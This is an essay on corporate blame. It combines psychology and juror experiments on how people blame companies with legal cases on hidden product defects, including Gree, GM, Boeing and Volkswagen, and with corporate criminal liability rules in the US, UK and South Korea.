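Some philosophers doubt that we can blame a company, because it has no feelings, and they make claims about ordinary people in support. Shoemaker says that people get angry with companies and then find they have nowhere to direct that anger. Sepinwall says that much of the point of blame may be to make someone feel bad. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments that bear on both claims, and on how jurors treat a company that knew about a danger.

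### Thinking without feeling

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain or joy. Tang and Gray report in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* that research since 2008 has found that people see organisations as having about as much agency as individuals but much less experience. In their 2008 research, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found people especially unwilling to say that a company can feel pain.

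*Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2014) reports four experiments on people's emotions toward companies. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too*, participants read online about an entrepreneur or a company that either stole customers' information or was driven into bankruptcy by a crime. They rated their anger or sympathy on a five-point scale. Participants were angry with the company when it was the thief, but they felt less sympathy for it than for the entrepreneur when it was the victim, partly because they thought it less able to suffer. Senior executives thought companies more capable of feeling, as did participants who read a description of Google that made it seem human.

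So people can be angry with something they don't think can feel. This counts against Sepinwall's argument as a description of how people blame, though she could still say their anger is misplaced. A company also doesn't have to seem much like a person to make people angry. Strohminger and Jordan's "Corporate insecthood" found that people think the average company is about as similar to a person as an ant is, according to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*.

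Mark Plitt, Ricky Savjani and David Eagleman scanned the brains of about 40 people as they considered short stories about companies, people and objects. The characters did something good, such as giving to charity, something bad, such as cheating on taxes, or something neutral, such as buying a printer. After each story, participants chose which of eight emotions best described their reaction. Brain regions that people use to think about other people were active for companies too, in almost the same pattern. But participants felt stronger negative emotions about bad acts by companies, and stronger positive emotions about good acts by people. Even a company's neutral acts produced brain responses closer to those for bad acts.

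The researchers concluded that the brain represents companies as social beings. An individualist can accept the scan results but doubt this conclusion, because a participant who reads that a company cheated on its taxes may picture the managers who did it. The scan would probably look much the same whether the participant was thinking of the company or its managers.

### The same wrong, done by a person or a company

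Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, gave people a story about harm to workers. Half read that a company caused it and half that an individual did. Participants judged the company more reckless and more morally wrong than the individual, although both had done the same things.

Jago and Pfeffer (2018), in *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, also tested this outside the United States. They asked 735 adults in Sweden, the UK, India, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines to rate ten wrongs, such as negligently polluting a stream, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.92 when a business was responsible and 3.72 when a person was. Among 129 American students, the averages were 3.80 and 3.45. The gap did not vary reliably between countries, but it was small in the international sample.

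In their next experiment, 200 Americans read news-style reports about five wrongs committed by either "Bill" or "NatCo". One was selling a building without telling the buyer it had termites, the closest case in these experiments to a hidden defect. Participants again judged the organisation more harshly than the person.

Jago and Pfeffer give two explanations. People assume that an organisation does more harm than a person, even when the harm is identical, and they think organisations are more blameworthy for what they do. The assumption about harm is a mistake in these cases. The belief about blame may be more reasonable, since people might think an organisation has more control over its conduct and fewer excuses. Pettit similarly argues that a company lacks the excuses its members have.

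Their last experiment compared blaming a whole organisation with blaming one employee. According to the American Council on Science and Health, in a typical story a company, or a particular person in it, falsely claimed that its food was organic. Participants punished the company more harshly when there was no individual to hold responsible. This is the reverse of Velasquez's fear that blaming companies protects the people in them. Many people seem to divide up punishment as if there were a fixed amount, even though blame doesn't work like that. A company that has hidden a defect therefore has something to gain from identifying a guilty engineer.

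Other studies have found that people judge a company less harshly than a person, or no differently. Haran found in 2013 that people saw a person's broken contract as a moral failing but a company's as a reasonable business decision. That result may not carry over to dangerous products, because the difference disappeared when the company's breach harmed the environment. Tyler and Mentovich found that people thought discrimination against women was worse when a single manager did it than when a company did. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants blamed a human, a group and a robot about equally.

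All these comparisons set a company against one person, so participants may have been reacting to its size or wealth. *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, by Tang, Koval and colleagues, avoided this by describing the same business in two ways. In one study, 213 people read about Keller's Market, described either as a catering company of three caterers who owned and ran it or as three caterers, Pauline, Trevor and Jan, who owned and ran it. In the story, the business served processed ingredients and mishandled an important order. Participants judged "the company" to have more control over what happened, and more responsibility for it, than "the caterers". The effect weakened when the story made clear that the caterers were in control.

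A collectivist could say that both judgements might be right, because participants were judging two different things, a company and three people. That would be plausible for Volkswagen, but it is hard to see what Keller's Market could control that its three owners didn't. The wording seems to have changed the blame even though the facts stayed the same. Tang and colleagues note that people hold animals, nature and gods responsible for bad events. So most people's willingness to blame companies is weak evidence that companies deserve it.

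How much people blame a company also depends on whether they prefer societies with a clear hierarchy. Dolan (2025), in *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds*, reports on research by Jeffrey Lees, Simone Tang and James Sidanius. In a study of 127 people, those with this preference judged corporate wrongs less harshly, even after the researchers allowed for whether they were liberal or conservative. The researchers suspected that these people saw less capacity for planning in a company that did wrong. A study of 666 people supported this, but one of 766 people did not. According to Lees, most liberals and most conservatives want to see corporate misconduct punished.

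### Putting a face on the company

In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, and people still called for tougher penalties. The drug company Valeant paid about a tenth as much for overcharging patients, and people seemed more satisfied. Tang and Gray suggest this was partly because Valeant's chief executive lost his job, so somebody visibly suffered. They ran experiments to test this explanation, since two cases can't establish it.

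In the first experiment, 302 people read a description of an invented manufacturer alongside a picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the company's capacity for feeling at 3.58 when they saw the building and 4.11 when they saw the chief executive. They rated the chief executive himself at 5.52, so they weren't confusing him with the company. The picture made no difference to their ratings of the company's capacity to plan and act.

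Tang and Gray had 200 people read that an electronics firm had used child labour, and that angry members of the public had insulted it online and sent it threats. Some saw a picture of the chief executive and read that the threats showed her face crossed out, while others saw a picture of the building. Those who saw the chief executive thought the threats caused more suffering. They were also more satisfied with the punishment, rating their satisfaction 3.27 out of 7 against 2.79 for the others. Tang and Gray found the same pattern in a preregistered repeat with 668 people. In another version, with 301 people, those who read that the chief executive had deep emotions were most satisfied.

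Apologies worked similarly. When a restaurant gave more than 30 customers food poisoning, 322 people rated its apology on social media. They found it more sincere when it came from the chief executive's account than from the restaurant's, and were more willing to forgive. An apology from a waitress did no better than one from the restaurant, although her picture showed the same woman as the chief executive's. The chief executive also did better in a further experiment, in which 601 people rated a more formal apology, but this result is less convincing because Tang and Gray enlarged the sample after the first results were too weak.

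These results support Shoemaker's view that angry people want remorse, and suggest that people look for it in a person when the company can't supply it. But satisfaction stayed below the middle of the scale in every version of the punishment experiments. The punishment consisted of insults and threats, so a fine or a prison sentence might have produced different results. The participants were onlookers, and Tang and Gray expect victims to react more strongly but didn't test any.

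Collins, who thinks that a company inherits some of its members' feelings, might welcome the finding that people perceive companies in roughly this way, but it doesn't show that companies feel anything. In the experiment, 301 people rated the firm's capacity for feeling at 3.15 when its chief executive was described as "an empty human shell" and 5.91 when he was described as having a "rich inner life". A company's publicity could create either impression. Tang and Gray warn that people may enjoy watching a chief executive suffer and lose interest in whatever caused the wrong. If the heater company sacked its chief executive, the tenant's family might feel better, but the toaster rule would still be in force.

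### What jurors do with a cost-benefit study

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu badly burned its passengers. In *Corporate risk analysis*, the economist Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's having compared the cost of preventing such fires with the value of the lives it would save. He wanted to know whether jurors punish companies for making the comparison at all, even when the companies do it well.

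Viscusi gave 489 jury-eligible Americans a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths, which is $4 million per life saved. The company kept the cheaper design and people died. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each participant read one version of the story and decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. Viscusi (2015) summarises the results and those of a later study of 206 people, which supplied the last two rows of this table.

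| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit study; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Study valuing a life at $800,000, the sum the court had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Study valuing a life at $3 million, the figure NHTSA then used | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did a study, but the company didn't use it | 89% | $3 million |
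| Study, with an explanation that similar ones had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued life most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi thinks the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number people start from when choosing their own. Jurors who wanted to tell the company that it had set too low a value on life had to pick a higher number.

Viscusi also blames *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know that it happened. In his account, jurors see a dead person and a part that cost a few hundred dollars, and they forget the thousands of cars that never caught fire. Robert MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't easily explain why awards differed between versions that all ended the same way. He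 thinks the results may partly reflect a clash of values between cost-benefit analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

MacCoun's suggestion fits what philosophers say about blame. The company in the first row thought the risk was insignificant, whereas a company that had estimated ten deaths knew what it was choosing. After another jury punished GM over the fuel tanks in its pickup trucks, jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew". Knowledge makes a person more blameworthy, so punishing a company more for what it knew isn't obviously a bias.

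But this doesn't explain why awards rose with the value placed on a life, since the companies in the second and third rows knew the same facts. None of the companies in Viscusi's summary told buyers about the risk, so some jurors may have objected to the secrecy rather than the calculation. A version in which the company printed the risk on the price sticker would have helped separate the two. Viscusi also had no version in which one person built the cars and did the calculation, so his study can't show whether jurors would forgive a person more easily.

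MacCoun adds that such experiments can reveal a bias but can't measure its size in real trials. Real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another, and groups seem somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

If real jurors behave like Viscusi's participants, companies have a reason not to study their products' dangers. Viscusi found no recent cost-benefit study of GM's ignition switch, and Valukas's report didn't mention one. That is weak evidence that GM feared juries, because its engineers thought of stalling as an inconvenience and so had no deaths to count. The incentive is also limited, because most participants punished the company that had done no study, and a company that studies a danger and fixes it may never face a jury. The risk falls on companies that study a danger and decide not to fix it. Still, managers can't know beforehand what a study will find, and a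 cautious lawyer may advise them not to do one. By Sarch's standard, a manager who suspected a danger and took that advice would be wilfully ignorant, though a jury might never find out.

Viscusi proposes protecting companies whose studies of safety features follow the federal government's methods and use its value for a human life, which was $9.1 million when he wrote. If a study showed that a feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could use the study in its defence, but victims couldn't introduce it as evidence. If the study showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company still left it out, the company would lose this protection.

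This would encourage companies to look for dangers, but it could also help them hide their findings from the people they injured. Viscusi suggests that companies might eventually file their studies with the Department of Transportation for approval. That version would work much better for hidden defects, because a company would have to tell the government about a danger before it could use the study to defend itself.

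## What have courts done to companies and to their managers?

A criminal court has to work out how a company can be guilty before convicting one, whereas the participants in Viscusi's experiments could punish an imaginary carmaker without doing so. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as knowing about a danger and deciding to hide it, and it isn't obvious whose mind counts when the defendant is a company. Courts have four main answers, and the one they use often determines whether prosecutors can convict the company, a manager or nobody.

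### Whose mind counts?

American federal courts use the broadest rule. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates the New York Central railway had paid to a sugar company. The Court's main reason was that companies did most of the country's business, so exempting them would have left the government with no effective way to stop the rebates.

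The rule applies even when the employee disobeys orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local hotel association. His managers had told him not to do this. French's test would probably clear Hilton, since the threat broke company policy. Prosecutors still rely on both decisions, as the U.S. Department of Justice did in its *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), in a case about dehumidifiers that caught fire.

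English courts took a narrower view. For most crimes that require a guilty mind, a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 case about a shipowner, was guilty. In 1971 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the idea to Tesco. One of its supermarkets had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager hadn't noticed that the reduced packets had run out. The judges held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, so his fault was not Tesco's. This rule makes a large company harder to convict than a small one, because the people who run a large company are seldom close to the events that kill someone.

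Under a third approach, courts add up what different employees know. The Bank of New England had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals to the government, and the trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. In 1987 a federal appeals court approved that instruction, reasoning that companies divide information into small pieces and should not be able to plead ignorance for that reason. But the jury also had to find that the failure was wilful, which it could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and in 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government prove a contractor's fraud by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from several employees.

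The fourth route leads to a manager and doesn't require a guilty mind. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In the early 1970s federal inspectors twice found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, he was fined $250, and in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

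The four rules give different results for the heater company, depending on which version of the story we use.

| Rule | The manager knowingly closes the file | A clerk archives the report under the old toaster rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's crime counts as the company's | Company guilty | Company not guilty, because no employee knowingly hid anything |
| Directing mind | Company guilty only if the manager is senior enough | Company not guilty |
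| Knowledge added up | Company guilty | Company knew, but a jury must still find something like flagrant indifference |
| Responsible officer | Chief executive guilty if he could have prevented it | Chief executive guilty if he could have prevented it |

Under the last rule, a court would convict the chief executive whether or not he suspected the heater was defective. That is closer to liability than to blame, and American courts confine the rule mostly to food, medicines and a few other closely regulated fields. A heater would come under the Consumer Product Safety Act. According to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025), a director, officer or agent commits a crime under that Act only by "knowingly and willfully" authorising, ordering or performing the violation.

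### Gree: the company and two of its managers

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires anyone who makes, imports or sells a consumer product to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, "immediately" about a defect that could seriously hurt people. The CPSC takes this to mean within 24 hours, but normally allows ten working days to investigate a doubtful case. Prosecutors charged nobody with the crime of failing to report a defect for more than forty years, until they charged Charley Loh and Simon Chu.

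Loh, the chief executive of Gree USA, and Chu, its chief administrative officer, each owned part of the company. It sold dehumidifiers made in China by its parent, Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai, and the two men ran a second company that also sold them. The compressors could overheat, and the plastic around them did not meet the fire-resistance standards of UL, an American safety organisation.

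According to the prosecutors' filing, in July 2012 the two men saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers burning and immediately thought of a recall and of the CPSC. They sent the CPSC's recall handbook to other officers and discussed the penalties they could face for keeping quiet. On 19 September, according to the filing, they met representatives of the parent company, confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

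More fires followed. An outside laboratory confirmed the danger, and the men's lawyer warned them that they had to report it. The men called what they were doing a "cover up" and kept selling the machines with false safety certificates, 285,596 of them between January and April 2013 alone. When they reported to the CPSC in March and April, they left out the defects and described the dehumidifiers as "safe for use as intended". They stopped selling in June and later received more than $6 million in bonuses for their dehumidifier work.

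Loh and Chu fit Valukas's definition of a cover-up, which he thought nobody at GM had met. They can't claim that their knowledge was scattered, that they mistook a fire for an inconvenience, or that the moral question never came up, because a lawyer was telling them the answer.

One couple bought a dehumidifier around mid-December 2012, three months after the September meeting. They probably would not have owned it if the two men had obeyed the law. It caught fire in September 2017, four years after the recall, causing at least $528,300 in damage and keeping them out of their home for about 11 months. Recall notices link the parent company's dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires, and *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (Grooms, Kaye and Howsare, 2025) reports that CPSC warnings link them to at least four deaths.

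The companies settled first, in October 2021, when the Justice Department announced a $91 million resolution with Gree USA, its parent and a Hong Kong affiliate. The total included $15.45 million in civil penalties that the companies had agreed to pay in 2016, so about $75.5 million was new. They also had to compensate any fire victims who had not yet been compensated. Gree USA pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. The parent and the Hong Kong company signed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors suspend charges against a company and later drop them if it pays and reforms. All three companies admitted that employees, including senior executives, knew of the defects and the fires in September 2012. The companies reported the fires about six months late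 and the defects about nine months late.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for each, and the defence asked for probation. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. She fined them $5,000 and $12,000, small sums compared with their bonuses. She said that their reputation and finances had mattered more to them than the danger to consumers.

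Loh's lawyer, Richard Steingard, complained of a "two-tiered" system of justice, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). He said the parent company had pressed Loh to delay the recall, and that its executives had got off lightly while only the Americans went to court. Prosecutor Natalie Sanders replied that prosecuting people living in China was practically impossible, and that under the Act a company's punishment has no bearing on an individual's.

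Steingard had a point about the parent company. Its representatives attended the September meeting, its senior executives knew of the fires, and it avoided a conviction. That is a reason to punish more people, but it doesn't excuse his client. If Chinese executives did press Loh, he has a version of the "I was ordered to" defense, but it is a weak one. He was a part-owner who stood to gain from the delay, and he later demanded more than $32 million from the parent to cover the recalled machines. Fischer was also unpersuaded when Chu's lawyer called Chu a minor participant compared with Loh. She reasoned that Chu had a responsibility to report the fires because he owned a third of the company and knew about them.

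Chu appealed within days of the sentence, according to *Landmark Product Safety Conviction Faces 9th Circ. Appeal* (Capriel, 2025). By mid-July both men had appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The next company to plead guilty under the Act was Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey firm that sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a faulty drain motor. In November 2010 it told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the air conditioners. Prosecutors alleged that it knew of at least 16 fires and was still selling them. In 2016 a woman died of smoke inhalation after her Royal Sovereign air conditioner caught fire, and her two children were injured. The company did not recall the machines until 2021. In April 2026 a court fined it $8 million, on top of a $16 million civil penalty, according to the U.S.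 Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*. The announcement mentions no charge against any person, including whoever told the CPSC about only two fires.

### General Motors: the company alone

Prosecutors in New York settled with GM over the ignition switch in September 2015. They charged the company with hiding a deadly defect from its regulator and with wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications). Under a deferred prosecution agreement, GM paid $900 million and accepted an outside monitor, and a judge dismissed the charges three years later. By the time of the settlement, prosecutors had charged no individuals, including the 15 people GM had removed.

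Preet Bharara, the federal prosecutor who announced the deal, told reporters that he had to apply the law as it stood. The rule in Park's case covered food, and no federal statute set a similar rule for cars, so he would have had to prove that a particular employee meant to deceive. Knowledge of the switch was divided among many people. Bharara said the investigation of individuals was not over, but no charges followed. In 2014, senators had proposed the Hide No Harm Act, which would have made it a crime to knowingly conceal a dangerous product, but Congress did not pass it.

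Four days after the GM settlement, a judge in Georgia sentenced Stewart Parnell to 28 years in prison. Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which had shipped peanut products contaminated with salmonella, some with false laboratory certificates. Investigators linked the outbreak to nine deaths. Although Parnell sold food, prosecutors didn't need Park's rule to convict him. They had emails, including one in which he told a plant manager to "just ship it", and they proved that he knew. Bharara's other explanation, that no one at GM could be shown to have known enough, therefore accounts for more of the difference between the two cases than his complaint about the law.

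That explanation is also incomplete. The staff who kept the airbag inquiry outside the regular recall process evidently knew enough to warn drivers. It is harder to prove that any of them intended to deceive the regulator, which the available criminal charge required.

### Boeing: a company that admitted a conspiracy of two

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down repeatedly because a sensor was giving false readings. Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but engineers later extended it to ordinary low speeds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided what training pilots needed did not hear about the change. They removed MCAS from their report, and it did not appear in the pilots' manuals.

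In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion. About $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to the families and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. The agreement also said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

Prosecutors charged one of the two, Mark Forkner. In November 2016 he had discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked at low speed, and had written to his colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said that he then kept quiet. The defence said that Boeing's engineers had not told him what they had changed, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing stood by its admission that two employees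 had committed a crime on its behalf, though the only one tried had been acquitted. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the jury decided only that prosecutors hadn't proved their case against Forkner, but they are hard to combine into a convincing account of who deceived the FAA.

The case against the company lasted much longer. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the government would choose a monitor. In May 2025 the department offered not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. O'Connor dismissed the case in November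 2025, writing that he doubted dismissal served the public interest but had no power to refuse it.

Some of the families appealed, arguing that the department had violated their rights as victims. The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled against them on 31 March 2026, and they asked it to rehear the case. They had long wanted prosecutors to charge senior managers, and they never accepted the company's payment as a substitute for finding out who had made which decisions.

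### Ford and Volkswagen

GM, Gree and Boeing faced charges of deceiving a regulator. Ford's 1980 trial was unusual because the charge was homicide. In August 1978 a van hit a Pinto from behind in Indiana, and three teenagers, two sisters and their cousin, died in the fire. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide. The state law he used had taken effect 41 days before the crash, so he had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during those 41 days.

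The charge was therefore mostly about Ford's failure to warn. Ford had announced a recall in June, under pressure from NHTSA, and its lawyers argued that it had moved as fast as it could. The judge kept out most of the company documents about the design, since they concerned earlier years and models, and the jury acquitted. Ford had faced a fine of at most $30,000, and the prosecutor had charged none of its staff. The verdict is weak evidence on whether Ford was to blame for the Pinto, because the jury heard so little about what the company did in 1970.

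Volkswagen's fraud concerned exhaust emissions rather than a part that might fail, but it led to more convictions of individuals than any of the cases above. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the cheating software and had cooperated with prosecutors, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled American regulators, got seven years. Federal agents had arrested him at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

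In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four other former Volkswagen managers and engineers, sending two to prison and giving the other two suspended sentences. It could not have convicted Volkswagen itself, because German criminal law applies only to human beings. Prosecutors had instead imposed a regulatory fine of €1 billion on the company in 2018. This is close to what an individualist would recommend, which is to find people guilty and make the company pay. It shows that a legal system can fine a company heavily without treating it as a criminal.

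### English law after the ferry

The Herald of Free Enterprise case had shown English lawyers the problem with having to find a guilty directing mind. In 1990 the company that had run the ferry stood trial for manslaughter with seven people, including the assistant bosun, the captain and several managers. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but he stopped the trial in October because the prosecution could not show that anyone senior enough to count as the company had been reckless. English judges also refused to add up several people's lesser faults, so the inquiry's finding that sloppiness ran through the whole company did not help the prosecution.

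Four years later prosecutors succeeded against a much smaller company. In March 1993 four teenagers had died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Two former instructors had warned the managing director, Peter Kite, in writing about safety at the activity centre that ran the trip. Kite more or less was the company, so his guilt counted as the company's. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, which judges later reduced to two, and fined the company £60,000. In 1997 a train passed a red signal at Southall in west London with its warning system switched off, and seven people died. The manslaughter charge against the train company failed, again because no guilty senior person could be identified.

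Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty under the Act if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management's role was a substantial element in the breach. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that any one person was guilty. The jury may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the company encouraged the breach or tolerance of it. The Act also covers duties owed when supplying goods, so a hidden defect could lead to a conviction.

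The conduct of the managers who joked about the warning lights would probably have been enough to convict the ferry company under this test. The case against the heater company is less certain. Its chief executive carried over a reporting system for toasters without checking it. That is a failure of organisation by senior management, but a jury would have to decide whether it fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

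The Act applies only to organisations. Section 18 bars prosecutors from charging a person with helping a company commit the offence, though they can still charge that person with ordinary manslaughter. The companies convicted have mostly been small or medium-sized. The first, Cotswold Geotechnical, had a handful of staff when a young geologist died in a trench collapse in 2008. Since small companies were already the easiest to convict, the Act has changed less than its drafters hoped.

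Parliament has since widened the old rule. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of fraud or another economic crime if a *senior manager* commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in running the company or a substantial part of it, so the rule can cover people well below the board. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was drafted to extend this to all crimes. Under the extended rule, the heater company would be guilty if the manager who closed the file ran the whole heater division, but perhaps not if he ran only its test laboratory.

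### South Korea's law on managers

Unlike the 2007 Act, South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act targets the people who run businesses. Since January 2022, they have had to set up and maintain a safety system. If they fail to do so and someone dies, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, roughly $700,000. The company can also be fined up to 5 billion won.

Most prosecutions under the Act have followed deaths at work, but it also covers deaths among the public from defects in certain products, public buildings and transport. Campaigners had pressed for the law after the ferry Sewol sank in 2014 and after the scandal over humidifier disinfectants, which were sold as safe for family use but damaged the lungs of many people who breathed them in. A court used older laws to jail the former head of the company that sold the best-known brand of disinfectant.

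In June 2024 a fire at Aricell's lithium battery factory killed 23 people. Batteries there had caught fire two days earlier, and the company had continued production. In September 2025 a trial court sentenced Aricell's chief executive to 15 years, by far the heaviest sentence under the Act up to then.

The duty in the Act resembles what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. A Korean prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the chief executive knew about a particular danger, only that they did not build a system that would have brought it to their attention. Unlike Park's rule, the Act requires the chief executive to have failed personally. It would suit the case of the chief executive who took a toaster company into bedroom heaters far better than any of the American rules do.

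### How often prosecutors charge people

Cases like these are famous because they are unusual, so they can't show how often a company settles and none of its staff are charged. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the American law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements made between 2001 and 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or declined prosecution of a company. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 104 of them, or 34 per cent. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers rather than senior executives.

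Garrett's figures cover bribery, fraud, pollution and much else, so they don't show what happens with hidden defects. They also end just before a change of policy. Eight days before the GM settlement, Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors that a company wanting credit for cooperation must hand over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. GM still received credit for cooperating, though nobody went to court. Later administrations loosened and tightened the rule.

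Criminal cases over hidden defects are very rare. Royal Sovereign's was only the second criminal resolution that any company had reached under the Consumer Product Safety Act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Prosecutors charged individuals in the first case and apparently not in the second, but two cases are too few to show how often individuals are charged. It is more significant that there were only two in half a century, given how many dangerous products companies recalled in that time.

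### What convictions tell us about blame

Garrett's two-thirds figure could mean that in most corporate crimes no individual deserves serious blame, and so that responsibility gaps are common. But we would expect the same figure if prosecutors settle with companies because companies have money, want certainty and don't need to be proved guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

The cases against individuals are a little more informative. Courts convicted people at Gree, the Peanut Corporation and the Lyme Bay activity centre, where a few people at the top had been explicitly told of the danger. Prosecutors failed, or didn't try, to convict individuals at GM, Boeing and the ferry company, where the information had passed through many people. We would expect this pattern if individuals in large organisations really are less to blame, but also if they are just as much to blame and it is harder to prove.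 Volkswagen counts somewhat against the first explanation, because it was larger than any of the others and had planned its fraud, yet courts found many people guilty.

Chance and record-keeping also affect who goes to prison, though neither makes one person more blameworthy than another. Gree's managers taped meetings and put their plan in a slide presentation, while GM employees took no notes at safety meetings. Schmidt went on holiday to Florida, while Winterkorn stayed in Germany.

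The length of a prison sentence is also a poor measure of blame. Federal guidelines turn the features of a crime into points, which judges use to calculate a recommended sentence. In the Gree case, Fischer added 20 points because the financial loss exceeded $9.5 million. She added two more, as prosecutors had proposed, for the conscious risk of killing or seriously injuring people. Most people would blame someone more for knowingly leaving customers with dehumidifiers that might burn their houses down than for defrauding them of the purchase price, but the financial loss added ten times as many points.

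A company's conviction also supports collectivism less than it seems to. Under the American rule, Gree USA was guilty because Loh and Chu were, and Velasquez could accept the whole judgment. He would say that the law treats their acts as the company's in order to make it pay. The 2007 Act is harder for him to explain, because a jury can convict a company under it when no individual has committed a crime. Even so, the jury has to find that senior managers organised things badly, and an individualist can say that the blame belongs to them. Parliament's decision to prosecute only the company, and to rule out charging those managers as accomplices, was a choice about whom to punish.

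## Should the penalty fall on the company, on its managers or on both?

Britain's 2007 Act punishes only the organisation, while South Korea's Act aims mainly at the people in charge. Both approaches have drawbacks. A fine on the heater company takes money from people who hid nothing. A prison sentence for its manager lets the company keep what it saved on connectors, and may not change how it files bad news.

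### Who pays a company's fine?

If a court fines the heater company £10 million, the company can charge more for its toasters, cut jobs or pay smaller dividends, so the loss falls on customers, employees and shareholders. This is Hasnas's objection to punishing companies. Shareholders in a large company don't run it and have no way of knowing what its managers hide.

Hasnas's main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. The partner in charge of the Enron work, David Duncan, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. In Hasnas's account, the firm's own indictment for the same offence destroyed it, not Duncan's plea. About 85,000 people in 390 offices lost their jobs, and almost all of them had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, too late to help them. Prosecutors never charged Enron, and Hasnas thinks this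 was obviously because most of the victims were its shareholders.

Hasnas accepts that the threat of collective punishment makes managers watch their staff more closely. But we could also reduce teenage crime by punishing teenagers' parents, and we don't, because the parents haven't committed the crimes. For the same reason, he argues that blaming a company doesn't justify punishing it as a collective.

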